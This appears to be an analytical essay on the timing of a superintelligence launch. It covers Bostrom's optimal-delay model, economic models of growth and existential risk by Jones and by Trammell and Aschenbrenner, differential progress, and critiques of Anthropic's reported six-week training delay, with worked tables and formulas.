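### How long is it worth waiting?

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so a choice between launching now and never launching is too simple. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch.

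Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. It costs people only about 1.25 points of their chance of reaching the long life, because half of those who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year gains about two points and costs about two, so it is time to launch. In general, the model launches when the risk reaches

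p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | 93% |
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
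| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk is soon low and people gain little by waiting longer. When it is slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. The longest waits come when progress is in between. An early launch can therefore be best even when the risk is still high. With a starting risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 14 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 69%.

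The model also overstates the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom assumes. He chose 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates start low and rise steeply with age. With a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for today's population growing older during the wait, the best wait in the 50% example rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%.

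### What if later years count for less?

Bostrom then adds a 3% annual discount on future years of life, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing value from each extra year. The table applies his formulas to the example in which a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year. The break-even column compares launching now with never launching.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best wait |
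|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 60 more years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years lose value | 61% | 8.4 years |

At a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth only 1.8 times as much as the 40 years, instead of 35 times, so people have less reason to gamble. Discounting therefore favours waiting here, although it favoured speed in the comparison between two long plateaus. If life after the launch is also much better, however, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

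Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. Raising it to a million years would shorten the best wait in the 50% example only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a longer life also makes it more important to survive the launch. One commenter wrongly thought that this change would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. The model's results depend on lifespans becoming several times longer, but beyond that their exact length has little effect.

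### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, if developers pause at that point, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and then by 25% over the next year, which removes nearly half of it in 1.3 years. Over the following five years, it falls by 5% a year, which removes less than a quarter of what is left.

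In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 50% today, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 20%. If developers could instead build AGI immediately, the best policy in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26%, six percentage points higher.

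The advice depends on that burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes without evidence from any comparable system. It also requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. He puts the leading company's advantage at a few months, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily. A badly designed pause could also backfire, for instance by moving the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

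He doesn't think developers should fix the length of the pause in advance. If they can test a system's safety, they should launch sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. Testing helps only if they are willing to act on a failure.

### Who gains from an earlier launch?

People who expect to die soon have the most to lose from waiting. In the 50% example, someone with a 6% annual chance of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should want to wait about three years, while a healthy 30-year-old should want to wait more than twenty. Bostrom adds that people who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually mean launching earlier.

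This conclusion would weaken if, as some people believe, life beyond about seventy added little value. Young people would then have the most at stake, and the optimal delays would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less attractive in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might fix. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

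### Do people care only about people alive today?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model gives no weight to future generations. He worries that Bostrom can publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as implications of a view he doesn't hold. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the preamble to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong says that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other important factors. In the comments, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible morality. Still, the paper presents the surgery analogy as the right one without always repeating that this assumes the person-affecting view, so a careless reader could easily take it for advice.

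Even modest concern for the future lengthens the best wait. One commenter recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and the best launch date moved back by at least four years in every case. With an initial 20% risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life. The longer wait cuts the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%, which on the impersonal view is worth far more than the life expectancy given up.

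Many living people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks love for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might accept a delay to protect their grandchildren while young people might want to hurry to save their parents. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis of existential risk. Another commenter doubted that this wish is strong, because people are having fewer children and politics is mostly about the living. That is fair evidence of people's priorities in ordinary times, but much weaker evidence of whether they would risk everyone's survival. Häggström expects that most people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

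### Who would agree to the operation?

A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström thinks the company should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When a LessWrong commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can work out which choices serve people's interests without settling who should choose. That is true, but it means that working out people's interests can't establish a company's right to launch.

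*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that the decision to launch could fall to a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion. They would launch sooner than most people want, even if everyone agreed about the probabilities.

Another commenter pointed out that in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong for other reasons. Both points are reasonable. But the second plan leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the gamble is even worse.

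### Would the medicine arrive, and for whom?

People alive today would lose much less by waiting for AGI if other treatments for ageing became available. Bostrom tests a case in which death rates fall to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI is possible but before anyone launches it. In the scenario with AGI five years away and a 50% risk today, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. A critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom admits such a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify going slower, but he noted that it has been slow so far and gave no probability.

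The treatments might also reach only some people. If only 3,000 billionaires received them, the world's average remaining lifespan would rise by about four hours. The break-even risk would be 25% if 1% of people received them and 94% if half did. Unequal access therefore undermines the case for a risky launch only if a small minority benefits.

The models leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Several commenters thought this was a serious omission. Even someone who cared only about their own future would have reason to wait if waiting made such outcomes less likely.

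### Can growth alone justify the risk?

The economist Charles Jones (2024) had already asked, in *The AI Dilemma*, when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. He starts with the gains in income. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives an example in which each year of use raises consumption by 10%. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

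If each year of use also carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. In general, it should continue while

δ · v(c) < g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth from using the AI and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people grow richer, v(c) rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches ten.

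How soon that happens depends on ζ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| ζ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If ζ is 2, well-being can rise only about a sixth above its present level, so even infinite consumption would justify a total extinction risk of at most 14%.

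This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, the break-even risk would be 50% even if nobody became any richer. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable when extra consumption can't. In both his model and Bostrom's, the strongest argument for taking a big risk is therefore that AI could help people live longer. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but little progress against ageing should be much more cautious.

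Jones's simple model also favours AI in one respect, because it assumes that without the AI, consumption would stay at today's level forever. If slower growth would eventually make people just as rich, using the AI would only bring the gain forward, whereas extinction would still be permanent. The acceptable risk would then be lower than in the table, especially for a planner who cares about future generations.

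People alive today could also shorten the wait by paying to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In Bostrom's 50% example, if such spending raised the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50%, the best wait would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch from 19% to 3.4%. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,230.

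## Can speed change the plateau or the chance of reaching it?

The claim that a slower society loses little assumes that it is as likely as a faster one to reach the plateau and that the plateau would be the same for both, but speed could change both the likelihood and the plateau itself.

### Which endings does progress bring nearer?

The value of a head start depends, as Ord pointed out, on what eventually ends humanity. His essay for Forethought sorts the possible endings into two kinds:

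| Endings that follow the calendar | Endings that follow progress |
|---|---|
| The sun burns out | People cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war |
| An asteroid hits or a supervolcano erupts | People use up their resources too early |
| | Bureaucracy or decadence builds up until society fails |

A head start adds time at the final level only if humanity's end comes at a fixed date. If the end comes at a fixed point in humanity's progress, a head start brings it forward too, so humanity loses the first slice of the curve, worth about v₀δt, and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which brings the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer good song.

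A head start can gain much more than it can lose. If a year on the plateau is worth twenty times as much as a year today, a one-year head start gains the value of 19 of today's years when the end comes on a fixed date, and loses the value of one when the end comes at a fixed stage of progress. The head start is worth having, on average, if the chance of a fixed date is above 5%. In general, that chance has to exceed v₀/v_end, the value of a year today divided by the value of a year on the plateau.

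*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog reply to Ord, also recommends acting on the assumption of a calendar ending. It argues that a society destroyed by its own technology probably never spread beyond Earth or governed itself well, so most of the value lies in futures where this doesn't happen. But a one-year head start adds only one year at the end of such a future, so its value depends on how good that year is, regardless of how many good years came before it.

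The stakes are also small, because a one-year head start adds very little to a long future. Speed would matter far more if it changed the chance of reaching the plateau.

### Is the danger per year or per invention?

Some of Ord's endings could belong to either category. Existing nuclear weapons could cause a disaster in any year, so the total risk grows the longer people live alongside them. A new and worse weapon would add its own danger no matter when someone invented it. Researchers call the first kind of danger *state risk* and the second *transition risk*.

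Suppose a society becomes safe once its technology reaches ten times today's level. That takes 116 years at 2% growth and 78 years at 3%. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe on the way.

| Source of danger | 2% path | 3% path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 21% | 14% |
| Ten dangerous inventions, 2% each | 18% | 18% |
| Ten dangerous inventions, 2% each on the slow path and 3% on the fast one | 18% | 26% |

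When the danger is per year, the faster society is safer because it spends less time exposed. When the danger is per invention, speed makes no difference because both societies make the same ten inventions. In the last row, the slower society is safer because hurrying leaves less time to test each invention. If a society faced both the yearly danger and the danger from the ten inventions, the faster path would be safer as long as hurrying raised the risk per invention from 2% to no more than about 2.75%.

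Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a general argument for speed on the first row. Let δ(A) be the yearly risk of catastrophe when technology is at level A. Total risk over all of history is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). The pace of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so doubling the pace through some range of technology halves the risk from that range. This is true even if faster progress takes society into more dangerous technology. People at the time would see the yearly risk rising and might blame the acceleration, but they would have had to pass through those levels anyway, and more slowly.

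In this model, a society that stops advancing and stays forever at a risk of 0.2% a year has an 86% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and the chance approaches 100% over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century repeated often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

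The argument works only if very advanced technology is safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The yearly risk at time t is

(1 + t)^k · (1 + t)^(−2)

where the first factor is dangerous technology and the second is the effect of safety measures that improve on a fixed timetable. With k at 0.5, total risk is finite and the society may survive. With k at 1.5, technology outruns the safety measures, total risk is infinite and the society certainly fails. Laws that take five years to pass, whatever engineers do, are safety measures of this kind.

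### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do offer a reason to expect risk to fall. Like Jones in his model of AI risk, they treat safety as a luxury, which people value more as they get richer. Risk rises at first because a poor society accepts dangerous technologies in return for higher living standards, then falls as the society grows rich and spends money to remove the danger. Economists call this pattern a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

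In their model, people consume a fraction x of what technology makes possible. They give up the rest by banning risky production methods, for example, or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The yearly risk is proportional to

A^α · x^β

with β larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the risk if policy stays the same, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. Suppose also that ζ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2, and hold the value of the future fixed. When technology has grown eightfold, the best policy cuts x to a quarter of its earlier level. Consumption still doubles, and the yearly risk halves instead of rising eightfold.

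At 2% growth the risk halves every 105 years, and at 3% it halves every 70. If the risk starts at 0.2% a year, the total risk over all future time is 26% with the slower growth and 18% with the faster. But if ζ is 1, the best policy only keeps the risk constant. Whether growth makes society safer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, as did the amount of danger from AI that Jones's society should accept.

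In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, slowing down makes people both poorer and less safe, while above it they have to choose between consumption and safety. Someone can therefore accept the model and still think AI companies are moving too fast.

David Thorstad criticised the original version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute, he objected that consumption drives risk in that model, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers his objection.

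Carl Shulman raised an objection in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that is harder to answer. He argued that countries take dangerous risks because they fear conquest, and that they will keep doing so however rich they become. The model instead has a single planner who decides how much safety everyone gets. A government with a rival bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit, and its rival may take the lead. The United States, for example, is several times richer than it was in the 1950s but still keeps thousands of nuclear weapons.

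A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised the possibility that risk is low now and will be very high at its peak. In that case, stagnation might be better than growing past the peak. Suppose stagnation carries a risk of 0.01% a year and getting past the peak carries a total risk of 30%. The total risk from stagnation stays below 30% for about 3,600 years and exceeds it after that. Someone who wants humanity to last a million years should still choose to grow past the peak, but has a good reason to wait if waiting makes the peak less dangerous.

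Growth may also fail to bring safety in time. Aschenbrenner concedes in the abstract of the original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly gets harder.

### What if the supply of ideas runs out?

The plateau itself may depend on speed. In most rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average, and the world's population may eventually shrink. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) shows that if ideas come from people and the population falls towards zero, knowledge stops growing long before it reaches any physical limit.

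The idea production function from earlier, dA/dt = L · A^φ, shows why. Suppose knowledge starts at 1, growing by 2% a year, while the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. The table gives the level at which knowledge stops rising.

| φ | Final level of knowledge | Final level with 50% more research effort |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 20 |

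When φ is 0, all future research only triples what people know today. An economy with 50% more research effort reaches a higher plateau, and the slower one never catches up because it has almost no researchers left by the time it levels off. Even a one-off 2% gain in what people know today would raise the final level in that row from 3 to 3.02.

Population decline therefore undermines the idea that a slower society reaches the same plateau later. It also undermines the idea of a long plateau, since few people would be left to enjoy it. Jones finds that a society can get stuck on this path if it adopts the best policies too late.

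The decline would have to continue for centuries, though, because a population shrinking by 1% a year takes about seventy years to halve. Nobody can forecast birth rates that far ahead. Governments might find ways to help people have more children, or groups that have large families might come to make up most of the population. AI systems that do research would also break the link between births and ideas, which is a reason to want advanced AI eventually, though not necessarily soon.

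In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that stagnation is also dangerous because a society can get stuck at a level of technology that it can't safely sustain. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people could have kept their living standards only by burning fossil fuels until they ran out or badly damaged the climate. A future society could likewise get stuck with the ability to make new diseases and no good defence against them. At a risk of 0.2% a year, a century of stagnation adds an 18% chance of catastrophe.

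Holding back a single technology can also push people towards something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power. People kept wanting more electricity, so where the campaigns succeeded, power companies burned more coal.

But restricting one industry is very different from stagnation. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth, but other industries kept growing and innovating for the next forty-five years. It quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that without AI there is a better than even chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century. That figure looks much too high given the history of nuclear power, although AI might have helped with more problems than reactors could.

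### What would people do with more time?

Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to make the next system safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, says safe development requires progress on safety, good ways to evaluate risk, and *capability restraint*, the ability to hold back more powerful systems.

In Bostrom's example, where the risk from launching superintelligence is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive was about nine years. On the impersonal view, individual deaths during the wait matter much less. The main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is m a year, and the risk from launching falls at rate r, survival is most likely if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

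m/(m + r)

| Yearly risk from other causes | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% | 77% |

Both survival figures are much higher than the 50% chance from an immediate launch. But if research removed only a thousandth of the risk each year, waiting would bring no benefit even in the first row. People who agree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about a long pause because they differ on how quickly anyone can make it safe.

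Extra time could also affect who ends up in charge. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. A government that replaced them with obedient AI systems might be impossible to remove. If the transition took twenty years instead of two, voters, courts and other governments would have more chances to notice the danger and stop it.

Once technology levels off, a bad government or a mistaken moral view could last as long as the plateau does. If it made a million-year plateau half as good, each extra percentage point of risk would mean an expected loss of 5,000 plateau-years. Growing at 2% instead of 3% lost only 34. A slower transition would make up for that loss if it reduced the chance of such an outcome by about 0.007 percentage points.

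Slowing down could entrench power too. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who fears that a world government strong enough to enforce an AI ban would make permanent tyranny more likely. The risk depends on the kind of restraint. An agreement to inspect large data centres for a few years is much less dangerous than a permanent ban that requires watching everyone who owns a computer.

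### Could people change the order instead?

People can also change which technologies come first. *Differential progress* means advancing protective abilities ahead of dangerous ones. Suppose someone will be able to design a deadly virus in ten years, and good defences will arrive ten years later. If each year in between carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6%.

| Change | Years without defences | Total risk |
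|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.6% |
| Everything arrives a year sooner | 10 | 9.6% |
| Everything moves 1.5 times as fast | 6.7 | 6.5% |
| Defences arrive five years sooner | 5 | 4.9% |
| Virus design arrives five years sooner | 15 | 14% |

Delaying virus design by five years would help as much as having the defences five years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour faster progress overall, but they agree that supporting vaccines and discouraging work that makes viruses easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

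Ord warns advocates of progress that favouring some kinds of progress over others may have uncomfortable consequences. If advancing everything together would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the other parts must be even worse than advancing everything. Scientific, technological and economic progress made nuclear weapons and climate change possible. This might mean that we should speed up moral and institutional progress and delay the other kinds, which most people who call themselves pro-progress don't have in mind.

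It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous. According to the blog reply to Ord, early nuclear physicists could have guessed that their work might lead to large explosives, but learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy cities. Differential progress is harder in basic science than in decisions close to a danger, such as whether to fund vaccine factories or publish the recipe for a virus.

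### What does a six-week delay do?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

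The delay will hardly slow AI down. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, about 6% of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues, including work on making models more capable.

The estimate measures calendar time, but Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. If the weights would otherwise have been stolen, preventing the theft could matter far more than a delay of two or three days. The delay is also a form of differential progress, because it holds back one step in building a more powerful model while safety work continues.

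The delay would also need to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Suppose that superintelligence will prevent all deaths, an assumption very generous to the case for speed, and that the delay postpones it by three days. About half a million people would die who might have lived. Even for someone who cares only about people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by about one in 16,000. Nobody has shown that it would, but that is a small reduction to expect from six weeks of work on security and alignment.

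Competition is a bigger problem. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could therefore use up much of a company's lead while slowing the field by a few days. If a less careful rival took the lead as a result, the delay might make the world more dangerous.

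Rules that applied to every company would avoid that problem at home and could have a larger effect. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is limited because companies can keep doing research with their previous best model, which is only slightly worse.

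On these estimates, Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would discover he was wrong. The criticism is fair, because a promise to stop is of little use without a test that could trigger it.

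The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Semafor's *View*, a column on the group's plan, argues that current AI could support years of innovation and economic growth even if companies stopped developing better models. If so, people would lose much less from a pause of a couple of years than from a general halt to progress, because they could spend the time building data centres and learning to use the models they already have.

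Like Bostrom, *Bootstrapping to viatopia* favours leaving the length of a pause open. It suggests starting with one month, which a leading country could manage alone without losing its lead, and extending the pause if that month's work shows that more time would help. Amodei likewise says he will extend Anthropic's delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. But a company pausing alone uses up more of its lead with each extension, so it may have to resume before its safety work is finished.
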